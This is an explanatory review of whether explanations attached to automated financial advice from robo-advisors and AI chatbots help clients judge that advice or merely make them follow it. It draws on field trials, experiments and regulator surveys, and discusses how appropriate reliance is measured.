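# Explanations of Automated Financial Advice: Do They Help People Judge It or Only Follow It?

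## Automated financial advice, its explanations, and how reliance is measured

Automated financial advice is guidance about saving, investing, borrowing or insurance that software produces with little or no human involvement. The two main forms are robo-advisors and general AI assistants. A robo-advisor is an online service that uses an algorithm to recommend a portfolio based on a client's answers to a questionnaire, and it may also manage the portfolio afterwards. A general AI assistant, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, is a general-purpose chatbot or agent built on a large language model. People ask these assistants about many subjects, including their pensions.

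Automated advisers often give reasons for what they recommend, and in some markets the law requires them to. In Europe, a firm that recommends a life insurance plan has to explain the choice in terms of the client's characteristics, so that the client can make a "fully informed decision", as Bertrand, Eagan and Maxwell (2023) note in *Questioning the ability of feature-based explanations to empower non-experts*. Whether the reasons have that effect is an open question. A client who reads the reasons for a bad portfolio may spot the flaw, or may buy the portfolio with more confidence. To tell which happened, a researcher has to know how the system produced the advice, what the client saw with it, and whether the advice was good.

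### How a robo-advisor works

Commercial robo-advisors appeared in the United States between about 2008 and 2012, with firms such as Betterment and Wealthfront. They offered low-cost, diversified portfolios to people with small balances or no human adviser, as Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2026) recount in *Agentic AI*, a history of software that acts for its users. Most still work in much the same way. Boulu-Reshef, Direr and Louafi (2026), in *Algorithmic Transparency and Portfolio Choices*, describe in detail the process a client goes through at an unnamed leading French robo-advisor.

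The client registers, starts a simulation and fills in a questionnaire. It covers her income, wealth, capacity to save, financial knowledge and attitude to risk, as well as what she is investing for, how long she means to invest and how soon she might need the money. An algorithm weights the answers and combines them into a risk score from 2 to 10. The rule is not linear, so a small change in one answer does not always change the score proportionally.

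The score then determines the portfolio. At a score of 2, 70% of the money goes into "fonds euro", a fund that protects the client's capital but pays low returns, and 15% each goes into bonds and shares. At 5, the split is 20% in the protected fund and 40% each in bonds and shares. At 7, none of the money is in the protected fund and 60% is in shares. At 10, all of it is in shares.

Before signing anything, the client can choose a safer or riskier profile from a "Modify" panel, which shows the other risk profiles and the allocation for each. She then confirms a profile, submits the legal documents and signs the contract. After that, the software on many platforms rebalances the portfolio when price changes push it away from its targets. On some American platforms, it also sells losing holdings to reduce the client's tax. Some firms add human contact to the automated steps. Vanguard's Personal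 Advisor Service, the subject of *Who Benefits from Robo-advising?*, does this for an advisory fee of 0.30% or less.

Much depends on the questionnaire. *Robo-advising* (2019), a paper on how such a service could learn a client's preferences from her choices, notes that performance depends strongly on assessing her risk tolerance accurately. But Gamba and colleagues summarise audits of commercial platforms in the US and Europe, carried out between about 2018 and 2020, which found that many questionnaires collected very little information and that the answers to some of the questions made no visible difference to the client's risk category. Two firms could also give a client the same risk label but quite different portfolios.

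Clients also make little use of their chance to object. In the same body of research, first-time users were the least likely to move off the platform's default, and investors who had previously held only shares stayed at a default of 50%. A client who never opens the "Modify" panel appears in the firm's data as having accepted the advice, whether or not she considered it first.

### Asking a chatbot instead

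A general AI assistant has no fixed questionnaire and no table that maps scores to portfolios. The user decides what to mention, and the assistant might not ask about what she leaves out, such as a debt or when she will need the money. It will also try to answer questions outside a robo-advisor's scope. *Robo-Advisors Beyond Automation* (Feng, Li and Liu, 2025) describes most robo-advisors as portfolio managers that leave out estate planning, retirement planning and much else that a human adviser would cover.

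Robo-advisors and chatbots also produce their reasons differently. Feng and colleagues distinguish analytical AI, the statistical models that optimise a portfolio and forecast its risk, from generative AI, which converses with the user and explains investment logic in plain words. In a robo-advisor with a chat window, the chat describes a separate calculation. A chatbot working alone can generate the recommendation and the reasons in the same text.

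An explanation is faithful if it states the factors that actually produced the recommendation. The French firm's designers can read their entire scoring rule, and Boulu-Reshef and colleagues built their explanatory chart directly from it. A chatbot has no comparable rule that a client or regulator could check its stated reasons against.

Robo-advisors and general assistants also differ in their legal position. Robo-advisors developed under older rules that require a firm to learn about its clients and recommend what suits them. Someone in the UK who loses money on a general assistant's investment tip has no formal route to redress, and many people do not know this. In April 2026, the survey company Yonder asked 5,026 UK adults with bank accounts about it for the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the country's financial regulator. The FCA's report, *AI Consumer Research*, found that only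 40% correctly recognised that they have no formal recourse when they act on advice from a tool such as ChatGPT or Gemini. People who already used AI for their finances did no better, at 39%, and 41% of them chose a protection that does not apply, such as a complaint to the Financial Ombudsman Service, compared with 21% of the whole sample.

In the survey, 16% used an AI tool for at least one personal finance task. Of these, 72% had it summarise, explain or simplify information, and 61% had it suggest what they should do. Among the 630 people who had used AI while shopping for or using a financial product in the past year, between 62% and 80%, depending on the product, said they compared its advice with other sources. For investments, 78% said they did so, 18% said they followed the suggestion and 6% said they ignored it.

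These answers are self-reported, and respondents could give more than one, so someone who compared the advice with another source may also have followed it. Looking at a second source also doesn't mean that a person caught an error in the first. In a result more relevant to explanations, the same survey found that 75% of people who have used AI trust it to explain things clearly, but only 23% trust it to avoid giving misleading information.

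### What counts as an explanation

In this literature, an explanation is anything a service shows with a recommendation to give the reasons for it. The term covers very different things. The examples below are invented, and all concern one client, a 40-year-old woman whom a service advises to hold 60% shares and 40% bonds.

| Kind of explanation | What the client might see |
|---|---|
| General description of the method | "Our algorithm draws on twenty years of market data." |
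| Feature-based | "Your 25-year horizon counted most in favour of shares; your small savings counted slightly against them." |
| Stated accuracy | "Our risk forecasts have held in nine years out of ten." |
| Comparison with typical clients | "People with your score usually invest for the long term and seldom withdraw early." |
| List of data used | "We had your age, income, savings and outstanding loans, all from your application." |
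| Written rationale | "Shares give your pension room to grow, while bonds soften the falls along the way." |
| Conversation | She asks why the portfolio has so few bonds, and a chatbot answers and takes her next question. |

Some explanations concern the whole system, while others concern a single recommendation. A general description or an accuracy figure is the same for every client. It can help a client decide how much to trust the adviser on average, but it doesn't help her tell when a particular recommendation is wrong. A feature-based explanation lists which facts about her affected the recommendation, and sometimes how much, which gives her something to compare with what she knows about herself.

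The labels for types of explanation are less precise than they seem, which makes results hard to compare between studies. In *Explainable AI and Adoption of Financial Algorithmic Advisors*, Ben David, Resheff and Tron (2021) had participants run a simulated lemonade stand for real money while an algorithm recommended how many cups to make. The general description was the phrase "based on data from lemonade stands over several years". The feature-based version added only that the advice drew on the player's previous sales and on market demand, without giving the weight of either. The accuracy version put the algorithm's certainty at 90%.

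The feature-based explanation in *Credit where credit is due* (Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues, 2025), an FCA research note on loan decisions, was a table of the factors the algorithm had considered, showing how important each was and in which direction it pushed the decision. Belton and colleagues also tested a list of every input available to the algorithm, including those it had not used, with each input's source and its average among past applicants. A still fuller version gave the decision rule itself, in the form "if X is greater than Y, then accept".

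The French chart is another borderline case. It compares a client with typical clients, though it looks feature-based because it has bars for investment horizon, need for cash, attitude to risk and financial capacity. Each bar shows an average over everyone with the same score, so two clients who score 7, one because of her wealth and the other because of her long investment horizon, see the same chart. Neither learns from it what drove her own score.

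General assistants mostly supply written rationales. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, an experiment on pension choices, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) showed some participants a paragraph explaining how the suggested portfolio balanced higher returns against stability and why it put little or no money in certain products. The format of an explanation varies separately from its content. Bertrand and colleagues gave clients of a simplified robo-advisor feature-based reasons in both a more textual style, which they call "dialogic", and a more graphical one.

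### Counting good and bad reliance

Appropriate reliance is commonly defined as following advice when it is correct and rejecting it when it is incorrect (Fok and Weld, 2023, *In Search of Verifiability*). Overreliance is following incorrect advice, and underreliance is rejecting correct advice. Compliance is following advice whether or not it is good.

The acceptance rate is the easiest measure to record. It is the share of all recommendations, good and bad, that people follow. It is the main outcome in the French field experiment, and Ben David and colleagues report the same kind of figure as "readiness to adopt". Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, observe that past research mostly looked for ways to raise such figures. They connect this to the adviser's motives. A seller who earns more when clients buy has little interest in helping them question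 the advice. Many robo-advisors have the same problem because they favour funds that their parent company issues.

A hypothetical example shows how acceptance can mislead. A service gives sound advice 90% of the time and compares two explanations, A and B, with no explanation.

| | Sound advice followed | Unsound advice followed | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 70% | 40% | 67% |
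| Explanation A | 80% | 50% | 77% |
| Explanation B | 80% | 25% | 74.5% |

The last column weights the other two by how often each sort of advice occurs. For A it is 0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × 50 = 77. A manager who looks only at overall acceptance will choose A. But A makes people ten points more likely to follow both sound and unsound advice, so they comply more but are no better at telling the two apart than they were without it. B also raises the following of sound advice by ten points, and it cuts the following of unsound advice from 40% to 25%. In every thousand recommendations, a hundred are unsound, and clients act on 50 of those with A, 25 with B and 40 with no explanation.

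Acceptance is a less reliable guide when the advice is worse. If only half of the advice were sound, the three acceptance rates would be 55%, 65% and 52.5%, and the explanation that protects people best would look worse than no explanation at all.

Reporting sound and unsound advice separately is therefore the minimum. It still leaves something out, because a client who would have picked the sound portfolio anyway counts as having followed the advice. Schemmer and colleagues deal with this by recording a decision before the advice arrives. The person chooses, sees the recommendation and chooses again. Where each of the three steps can be right or wrong there are eight possible sequences. In four of them the advice merely matches the person's first choice, and they set those aside, since agreement gives no sign of who relied on whom. From the rest they build two fractions:

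$$\text{relative AI reliance} = \frac{\text{person first wrong, AI right, person switches to the right answer}}{\text{all cases where the person was first wrong and the AI right}}$$

$$\text{relative self-reliance} = \frac{\text{person first right, AI wrong, person keeps the right answer}}{\text{all cases where the person was first right and the AI wrong}}$$

Suppose that, of 100 people, 40 start with a wrong answer and get correct advice. If 24 of them switch, relative AI reliance is 60%. Another 20 start with a correct answer and get wrong advice. If 15 of them keep their answer, relative self-reliance is 75%. The other 40 agreed with the advice from the start, so neither measure counts them. Someone who always follows the advice scores 100% on the first measure and zero on the second, and someone who never follows it scores the reverse. An explanation that only makes people more compliant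 raises the first and lowers the second. In Schemmer and colleagues' own experiment, on spotting fake hotel reviews, feature-based explanations raised the first and left the second roughly unchanged.

Some of an adviser's errors follow a pattern that a person might learn to see, and others are random. If all the errors are random, nobody can pick them out, and the best policy is to follow the adviser every time if it is better than you on average and never if it is worse. A low relative self-reliance may then reflect the task more than the person.

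The two-step procedure also differs from what most clients experience. At the French firm, clients see the recommended profile before they choose one themselves. Fok and Weld note that seeing an explanation before forming a view can anchor people to the recommendation. An experiment that asks participants for their own answer first removes much of that risk, so it may understate how much explanations mislead people in ordinary use.

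### When is financial advice bad?

All of these measures except acceptance require someone to mark each recommendation right or wrong. That is easy when the task is to judge whether a hotel review is genuine or fake, but hard when the recommendation is a portfolio. This difficulty is probably the main reason studies of financial advice so often measure acceptance instead.

One difficulty in measuring appropriate reliance on financial advice is that investment outcomes depend partly on luck. A well-diversified portfolio can lose a fifth of its value in the year after a client buys it, and a reckless bet can pay off. Fok and Weld distinguish "outcome-graded" reliance, which is judged by how things turned out, from "strategy-graded" reliance, which is judged by whether following the advice was sensible at the time. The distinction matters in finance because investment outcomes are mostly noise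 over the few months that an experiment can run.

The other difficulty is that clients differ in how much risk they want. Choi and colleagues gave the same table of eleven Korean pension products to GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o, two OpenAI models that were among the best available when the experiment ran in spring 2024. GPT-4 Turbo produced a concentrated portfolio weighted towards products with high past returns and high risk, while GPT-4o spread the money more widely and favoured safer products. Neither portfolio is wrong, since a 35-year-old saver with a secure job might reasonably want the first and a 55-year-old colleague the second. The researchers could measure how far people moved towards the portfolio they saw, but because the task had no correct answer, they could not tell who had been right to move.

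Asking what a professional would have recommended does not settle it either. Feng and colleagues cite evidence from Canadian households that the adviser's own preferences explained more of the variation in clients' portfolios than the clients' risk tolerance, age or investment horizon did. Clients in very different situations ended up with similar holdings, at a cost of around 2.5% a year.

Researchers have three ways to avoid this problem. The clearest is to use a dominated option, a choice that leaves the investor worse off than an available alternative whatever the market does. For example, two funds might track the same share index equally well, but one charges 0.2% a year and the other 1.2%. On £10,000, the second costs about £100 more in the first year, and no attitude to risk can justify choosing it. An experimenter can have a chatbot argue for the more expensive fund and count how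 many people buy it. This method covers only some bad advice, because much of the bad advice people get in real life is bad only for the particular person who gets it.

Researchers can also measure reliance by planting errors. Belton and colleagues showed 8,860 UK adults a set of five loan decisions, three of them wrong by design. In one, the algorithm counted a debt collection account that, according to the applicant's profile, had never existed. In another, it turned down someone who earned £180,000 a year and used 11% of her available credit, because it looked at a single factor and ignored the rest. In the third, it overlooked an income of £280,000. Participants could directly check only the false debt record. The other two decisions counted as wrong because they departed from the researchers' own predictions of who would miss a payment, a defensible standard, but one that a participant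 could reasonably dispute. The method carries over fairly easily to investment advice, since a robo-advisor can make the same sort of mistake by recording the wrong age or omitting a debt.

The remaining approach is to check whether the advice fits the client's circumstances. Suppose the French algorithm gave a score of 10, meaning all shares, to a retired woman who needs the money for a flat in eighteen months. The advice would be unsuitable even if shares rose and she made money. This standard is close to what suitability rules already require of firms. It allows for luck and differences in taste, but only when the case is extreme enough that any competent adviser would agree, so it can't determine whether a client should score 6 or 7.

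A mismatch between the advice and the client also tests a different ability. To turn down the more expensive of two index funds, a client has to notice the fee and know that it matters, whereas turning down a portfolio that does not fit her life requires comparing the advice with her own plans and debts, which she knows better than the software does. An explanation could help with one of these tasks but not the other.

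## Four views of what explanations do

Researchers and regulators disagree about what explanations of automated advice do for the client. Some think explanations let her check a recommendation before she acts on it. Others think they mostly persuade her, whether or not the recommendation is good. Sceptics of both positions say explanations have little effect compared with what she already wanted and what happens if she does nothing. A fourth view is more about value than behaviour. If the advice is better than her own choices, she gains by following more of it, even if the explanation merely persuaded her, so someone can believe that explanations persuade and still welcome them.

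### Reasons let people check the advice

In August 2016 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, invited proposals for a programme on explainable AI. Machine learning had produced systems that worked better than the older rule-based ones but could not show how they reached an answer. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), the call for proposals, set the goal of helping users "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" such systems. Its example was an intelligence analyst whose software recommends activity for further investigation. Such software raises many false alarms that the analyst has to reject, so an explanation that led her to accept every alarm would not meet that goal.

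David Gunning ran DARPA's explainable AI programme. His paper with Aha, *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (2019), lists what a user should know after working with an explainable system, including when it will succeed, when it will fail and why it erred. The programme also required each research team to test explanations by having users perform a task with full explanations, with partial ones, with none, and with an ordinary system that could not explain itself. The proposed measures included task performance and appropriate trust as well as satisfaction. The field therefore began with a standard close to appropriate reliance, which user satisfaction alone could not meet.

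The consumer-protection case applies the same idea to clients, and is stronger in one respect because clients know their own plans. If a robo-advisor's explanation lists a twenty-year horizon as the most important factor, a client who plans to buy a house in two years can see the mistake without knowing any finance. A regulator who inspected the firm's formula would miss it, because only the input is wrong.

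European lawmakers have long relied on informed clients in this way. In *Good Financial Advice* (2011), Bhattacharya, Hackethal and colleagues write that the EU's Markets in Financial Instruments Directive is meant to protect small investors by making products more transparent, and that German law requires firms to disclose the fees and kickbacks they earn on a sale. They add that disclosure helps only if customers can use it to make better decisions, which their own research led them to doubt.

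The optimists have some theoretical support. Free information cannot, on average, harm a person who reasons perfectly, because she can always ignore it. The dispute is over how closely real clients resemble her. DARPA had in mind professionals who use a system daily and can learn how it behaves, whereas a robo-advisor's client may choose a portfolio once in ten years.

### Reasons persuade, whatever the advice is worth

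The best-known evidence that people respond to the mere presence of a reason comes from an experiment at a photocopier. In *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action*, Langer, Blank and Chanowitz (1978) had an experimenter approach 120 people who were about to use a copier at the City University of New York and ask to go first. Some people heard only the request, some also heard a real reason ("because I'm in a rush"), and the rest heard "because I have to make copies", which gave them no new information.

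| | No reason | Empty reason | Real reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small favour (the experimenter had fewer pages) | 60% agreed | 93% | 94% |
| Large favour (the experimenter had more pages) | 24% agreed | 24% | 42% |

Langer and colleagues concluded that people often follow a script of agreeing to a small favour when given any reason. Once the favour is inconvenient, they start to consider the content of the reason.

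It is unclear which row of the table describes a client choosing a pension. The large stakes suggest that an empty reason would fail. But the copier experiment varied the effort of agreeing, and accepting a recommended portfolio takes one click, which is less effort than thinking about whether to accept it.

The result is also much less certain than its fame suggests. The groups that faced a small favour had 15 or 16 people each, so the gap between 60% and 93% amounts to five people. In *Mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness*, the statistician Andrew Gelman (2024) gives that gap as 33 percentage points with a standard error of 14, and notes that the researchers had many comparisons to choose from. With both sizes of favour pooled, the empty reason raised agreement by 12.5 points, with a standard error of 11. In *Mindlessness or mindfulness*, a partial replication from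 1985, Folkes ran three more copier studies and did not reproduce the pattern. People agreed less often when the stranger said "because I don't want to wait" than when the stranger claimed to feel really sick, so they were evidently listening to the reason. Langer and colleagues replied, sensibly, that people are sometimes mindful and sometimes not, which is a much weaker claim than the popular lesson that any "because" will do.

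Still, the persuasion view requires only that clients cannot tell whether a plausible reason supports the particular advice they are given. It doesn't depend on the photocopier study, or on empty reasons working as well as real ones. For example, "Shares give your pension room to grow" is true, but it could be said of a good portfolio or a terrible one.

Ye and Johnson (1995), in *The Impact of Explanation Facilities on User Acceptance of Expert Systems Advice*, studied a case closer to financial advice. They gave twenty practising auditors the conclusions of a simulated expert system, a program that applies rules taken from human specialists. The system could explain itself by tracing its steps, justifying them or describing its overall strategy. Explanations made its conclusions more acceptable to the auditors, and justifications changed their attitudes most. Ye and Johnson expected the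 finding to hold in other fields where decisions call for judgement, matter a great deal and "cannot be readily verified". Portfolio advice fits that description well. They treated greater acceptance as a success, and for a sound system it may have been. But the experiment does not show whether acceptance rose because the auditors checked the reasoning and found it good or because the explanations persuaded them without such checking.

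More recent work measures how people feel about an answer separately from how well they perform with it. In the preregistered experiment *Explaining Too Much?*, 559 people solved ten logic problems like those in American law-school admission tests, with help from a language model. Those who saw a summary of the model's reasoning beside its answer trusted it more than those who saw the answer alone, but performed no better.

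In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause of this kind of effect by having language models, standing in for lay readers, judge forecasts of a household's electricity use. Adding a fluent written explanation to the figures it described did not improve judgements of a forecast's accuracy. With the explanation, 39% of judgements were correct, compared with 42% without it. Explanations raised confidence across the experiments, and a control with uninformative text showed that the rise came from the presence of text, whatever its content. When the inputs were abnormal, explanations made the models less likely to flag an unreliable forecast. Because no people were tested, these results are little more than a reason to run the experiment on people.

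### Defaults and habits matter more than reasons

One reason to doubt that explanations do much is that investors often ignore advice altogether. In *Is Unbiased Financial Advice to Retail Investors Sufficient?*, Bhattacharya, Hackethal and colleagues (2012) worked with one of Germany's largest brokerages, which offered free advice to about 8,000 randomly chosen customers. The advice came from a commercial portfolio optimiser and did not favour products with high commissions. About 5% of the customers accepted. Most of those then ignored the recommendations, and more than a third traded against them, buying securities that the adviser had not recommended or selling ones it had recommended keeping.

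Neither a lack of information nor a reluctance to trade seems to explain this. Bhattacharya and colleagues describe what the customers received as extensive and clear. Following the advice would have meant replacing three quarters of the average portfolio, but the customers were already turning over 70% of their holdings every year. The researchers suggest that so many changes at once may have looked too cumbersome, and that customers might not have trusted the source.

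A default avoids some of these obstacles because the client no longer has to act. *On the Benefits of Robo-Advice in Financial Markets* (Lambrecht, Oechssler and Weidenholzer, 2026) measured how much difference that makes. The researchers recruited 1,000 people in the UK, 742 of whom managed £50 of experimental money for ten weeks in 2022. At the end, the researchers paid 100 randomly chosen participants the value of their portfolios.

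Each week the participants could divide their money among up to four assets. One resembled cash and lost 10% a week. Two were gambles, each of which paid back 280% of the stake in one of three equally likely states of the world and 10% in the other two. The fourth, added in week seven, was a trap. One group invested without advice. A second received a weekly recommendation matched to each person's attitude to risk. For the third group, the same recommendation took effect automatically unless the participant overrode it. Neither advised group received any real explanation, as they learned from the instructions only that the researchers had calibrated the algorithm to their preferences.

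By week ten, 39% of the people investing alone held only the cash-like asset, compared with 25% of those with advice and 0.4% of those with the default. Participants moved their portfolios in the right direction in 19% of weeks on their own, 40% with advice and 90% with the default. The 90% is partly mechanical, because the algorithm made the moves. But people in the default group could refuse them, and about a third of their active visits to the platform were to refuse.

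How advice is delivered can matter even when its content stays the same. Back, Morana and Spann (2023), in *When do robo-advisors make us better investors?*, studied the disposition effect, the tendency to sell investments that have risen and keep those that have fallen. Access to a robo-advisor reduced this effect. When the robo-advisor had a name and could chat, participants asked for its advice less often and showed a stronger disposition effect. The difference disappeared when participants received the advice without having to ask for it.

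None of this tests explanations directly. Lambrecht and colleagues gave almost no reasons to either advised group, so a supporter of explanations could reply that the second group ignored so much advice because nobody had told them why it was good. But the evidence does suggest that a paragraph of reasons would have to compete with other strong influences on what clients do. On this view, a rule requiring explanations would do little harm and little good, and regulators should focus on what happens to clients who never read anything.

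### Following more advice is good when the advice is good

The German customers were worse off for ignoring their adviser. Its recommendations would have cut the share of German stocks in their portfolios from 52% to 31% and moved more money into diversified index funds. Among customers who followed the advice, the least financially sophisticated saw their portfolios improve most. Customers whose investments had done worst were less likely to accept the offer of advice. On this view, the typical problem with financial advice is underreliance, and anything that honestly persuades people to follow it, including a friendly paragraph of reasons, is welcome. Bhattacharya and colleagues proposed building more trust and making recommendations easier to carry out.

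Lambrecht and colleagues measured the same problem in money. They used the certainty equivalent, the sure sum that an investor would value as highly as her risky portfolio, and compared each person's choices over the ten weeks with the best ones for someone with her attitude to risk. By this measure, people investing alone lost £10.00 of their £50, those with advice lost £5.37, and those with the default lost £2.55. Advice therefore saved £4.63 and the default a further £2.82, although the default did more than advice to keep people invested.

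The figures rest on a rough estimate of each person's attitude to risk, taken from a single choice among five lotteries. The trap asset needs no such estimate. Per £100 invested, it paid £120 in two states of the world and £36 in the third. Anyone could beat it by putting £40 in the cash-like asset and £30 in each gamble:

- In either of the first two states, one gamble pays £84, the other £3 and the cash-like asset £36, which makes £123.
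- In the third state both gambles pay £3 and the cash-like asset £36, which makes £42.

The mixture pays more than the trap in every state, so the trap is a dominated option. This is hard to see because the trap beats each of the other assets individually in two of the three states. People investing alone put about 14% of their money into it, compared with 5 or 6% in the advised groups. One participant emailed the researchers that "Asset D is clearly the most attractive of the choices" and promised to overrule the algorithm from then on.

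An explanation containing those few sums would have let that participant check the advice, and it would have been persuasive for the right reason. When advice is sound, checking it and being persuaded by it both lead a person to follow it. The experiment could not show when the two lead to different decisions, because the algorithm's advice was always optimal by design.

### When does more compliance help?

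Real advisers are sometimes wrong, so the case for greater compliance needs a condition. Let $p$ be the share of recommendations that are sound. Suppose that an explanation raises the following of sound and unsound advice by the same amount, $d$. Let $G$ be what a person gains when the explanation wins her over to sound advice, and $L$ what she loses when it wins her over to unsound advice, each measured against what she would otherwise have done. The average change per recommendation is

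$$\Delta = p\,d\,G - (1-p)\,d\,L = d\,[\,pG - (1-p)L\,].$$

The explanation therefore helps on average when

$$pG > (1-p)L.$$

Whether the explanation helps does not depend on the size of its effect, $d$. A more persuasive explanation makes the overall gain or loss larger. If nine in ten recommendations are sound, the explanation helps as long as the typical loss from an unsound recommendation is less than nine times the typical gain from a sound one.

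That margin is probably comfortable for ordinary mistakes, such as a slightly high fee, but rare disasters quickly use it up. The table shows invented amounts for a thousand recommendations, assuming an explanation that makes people ten percentage points more likely to follow any advice.

| Sound advice | Gain per person | Loss per person | Total gained | Total lost | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
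| 90% | £100 | £300 | £9,000 | £3,000 | +£6,000 |
| 90% | £100 | £2,000 | £9,000 | £20,000 | −£11,000 |
| 99% | £100 | £20,000 | £9,900 | £20,000 | −£10,100 |

In the bottom row, the adviser is right 99 times in 100, and the explanation leads only one extra person to follow unsound advice. That person moves her pension into a ruinous investment, and her loss exceeds the total gain of the 99 people who each made £100. A short experiment, or a firm's own trial, could easily miss a loss this rare.

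The condition also treats $p$ as a fact about the adviser's skill, although a seller can choose it. Suppose a firm earns £40 when a client buys its expensive fund and £5 when she buys a cheap one, and expects £15 in penalties each time it recommends the expensive fund. Without an explanation, 40% of clients follow unsound advice to buy the expensive fund and 70% follow sound advice to buy the cheap one. The firm then earns an average of £1 from recommending the expensive fund (40% of £40, less £15) and £3.50 from recommending the cheap one. If an explanation raises both rates by ten percentage points, the firm earns more by recommending the expensive fund, at £5 compared with £4.

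If the firm makes that switch for one client in ten, the share of sound advice falls from 90% to 80%. With the gains and losses in the top row of the table, a thousand recommendations were worth £51,000 to clients before the explanation. With the explanation, they would be worth £57,000 if the firm's behaviour stayed the same, but they are worth £34,000 after the switch. The condition still holds, since 80% of £100 is more than 20% of £300, yet clients are worse off than they were with no explanation. This is because the formula compares following more with following less of a given mix of advice, and leaves out the explanation's effect on the mix.

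Human advisers give some grounds for this worry. In the audit study *The Market for Financial Advice* (2012), people posing as clients visited financial advisers. The advisers pushed actively managed funds even on those who presented a well-diversified portfolio with low fees.

### Where the views part

These views predict different effects of adding reasons to a recommendation and changing nothing else. If defaults and habits decide most of what clients do, their behaviour should barely change. If it does change, what matters most is whether they follow unsound advice more or less often. They should follow it less if explanations help them check the advice, and more if explanations persuade them. In both cases, they should follow sound advice more often. If an explanation makes clients follow less unsound advice and no less sound advice, it helps at every value of $p$, so the gain-and-loss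 condition is unnecessary.

People's ability to check advice may depend on whether the explanation includes something they can compare with their own knowledge. A client will notice if it cites a debt she never had, but she can't test a forecast of bond returns. The adviser's interests also matter. A firm that profits from the sale can choose which reasons to show as well as which fund to recommend, so results from neutral advisers may not apply to it. Even a useful explanation takes time that the client could spend reading something else, such as what the adviser earns if she accepts or how often its past advice turned out badly.

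## Do explanations change how much financial advice people follow?

The simplest way to measure the effect of explanations is to give two groups the same recommendation and explain it to only one. Researchers have done this with clients of a working robo-advisor, pension savers choosing a portfolio, and people playing a game for small sums. The clients and pension savers behaved much the same with or without an explanation, but the players responded to some kinds of explanations, most of all after the adviser had made a mistake.

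### A chart on a working platform

Boulu-Reshef and colleagues ran the trial that comes closest to ordinary use. For 105 days, the French robo-advisor showed about half of its users, chosen at random, a bar chart beside their recommended risk score and portfolio. The other users saw only the recommendation. Anyone who started again later saw the same version. The trial covered 4,645 contracts for a tax-efficient savings plan, signed by 3,856 people. Their average age was 38, and about 87% were novice investors.

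Clients accepted the recommended score in 55.26% of the 2,291 contracts with the chart and 54.63% of the 2,354 without it. If the chart had no effect, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about two times in three (p = 0.666).

A high p-value does not tell us how large an effect the trial could have missed. A rough 95% confidence interval, in percentage points, does:

$$0.63 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{55.26 \times 44.74}{2291}+\frac{54.63 \times 45.37}{2354}} \approx 0.63 \pm 2.86$$

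The chart's true effect on acceptance therefore probably lies between a fall of 2.2 points and a rise of 3.5. The formula for this interval treats every contract as a separate decision, although some clients signed more than one. Even if each client had decided the same way every time, the interval would widen only to between a fall of about 2.8 points and a rise of about 4.1. The chart is thus unlikely to persuade one in ten doubtful clients to accept the advice.

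Acceptance varied far more with what the algorithm recommended. The rates below are calculated from the trial's counts of contracts and of departures from the advice, for both groups combined.

| Recommended score | Portfolio held in shares | Contracts | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 6 | 15% to 50% | 1,069 | 85% |
| 7 | 60% | 391 | 65% |
| 8 | 70% | 1,120 | 49% |
| 9 | 80% | 1,869 | 37% |
| 10 | 100% | 196 | 82% |

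Of the 2,093 departures, 1,645 were towards more risk. Nearly three quarters of the clients who turned down a score of 8 chose 10, the portfolio made up entirely of shares. Boulu-Reshef and colleagues suspect that many clients already wanted that portfolio, in which case the recommendation hardly mattered to them, with or without a chart. Sceptics about explanations would expect this. The chart also probably could not have changed such a client's mind, since it gave no reason to prefer 80% in shares to 100%.

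The client's device and experience were also associated with larger differences in acceptance than the chart was. People on a phone had 37% higher odds of accepting than people on a computer, and first-time users had 39% higher odds than returning ones. Either increase would raise a 50% chance of accepting to about 58%. In the same analysis, the chart's estimated effect was 1% higher odds. Nobody assigned clients to phones, though, so people who invest on a phone may just be more willing to accept what they are offered.

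This is a fairly precise null result, but the explanation tested was weak because the chart contained none of the client's own answers. Suppose a client types 20 years as her investment horizon when she means 2. The chart would show her the same long bar for horizon that it shows everyone with her score. She might notice that she doesn't resemble the typical client, but she could not see that the algorithm had used the wrong number. If the chart had helped people find such mistakes, some of them would presumably have filled in the questionnaire again. But clients who saw the chart completed the process no more often than those who didn't, with both groups averaging about one and a half times per client.

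One result hints that some people used the chart to question the advice. Among computer users who chose a safer portfolio than the one recommended, those with the chart went about 0.4 of a score further below the recommendation. This effect shrank and was no longer statistically significant once the researchers controlled for whether the client had used the platform before. It also came from one of several subgroups, so it is weak evidence.

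A more serious limit is that the researchers could analyse only signed contracts, because the firm would not disclose how many people started the process. The data therefore omit clients who saw the chart, decided that the service had misjudged them and left, so the study cannot compare them with the people whom the chart reassured enough to sign. If the firm split its users evenly, the totals of 2,291 contracts with the chart and 2,354 without it are compatible with anything from about 8% fewer signatures with the chart to 3% more. That range rules out a large loss of clients, but not a modest number of well-judged refusals.

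### A paragraph of reasons for a pension portfolio

A client of the French firm either accepts her score or changes it. Choi and colleagues used a finer measure, how far people move towards the advice. They recruited 400 employed South Koreans aged 35 to 55 whose workplace pensions leave the investment choices to them. Each participant divided an imaginary pension balance among the eleven products, saw a portfolio suggested by an AI system, and divided the balance again. A bonus of up to 30,000 won (a little over $20) depended on how the final portfolio performed in a simulation.

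Participants were randomly assigned to see either the aggressive portfolio from GPT-4 Turbo or the conservative one from GPT-4o. Half of those who saw each portfolio also read a short written rationale, making four groups of 100.

The main outcome, pass-through, is the share of the difference between the two recommendations that shows up as a difference between people's final portfolios. It would be 1 if everyone copied the advice and 0 if everyone ignored it. For example, the aggressive recommendation put 60% of the money in high-risk products and the conservative one put 20%, a gap of 40 points. The final portfolios of the two groups differed by 13.7 points, so pass-through was about 0.34.

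Choi and colleagues' headline figure uses the weights of all eleven products at once. Write $r_A$ for the aggressive recommendation, $r_C$ for the conservative one and $p$ for a participant's portfolio, each as a list of eleven weights. The portfolio's position between the two recommendations is

$$a(p)=\frac{(r_A-r_C)\cdot(p-r_C)}{\lVert r_A-r_C\rVert^2}.$$

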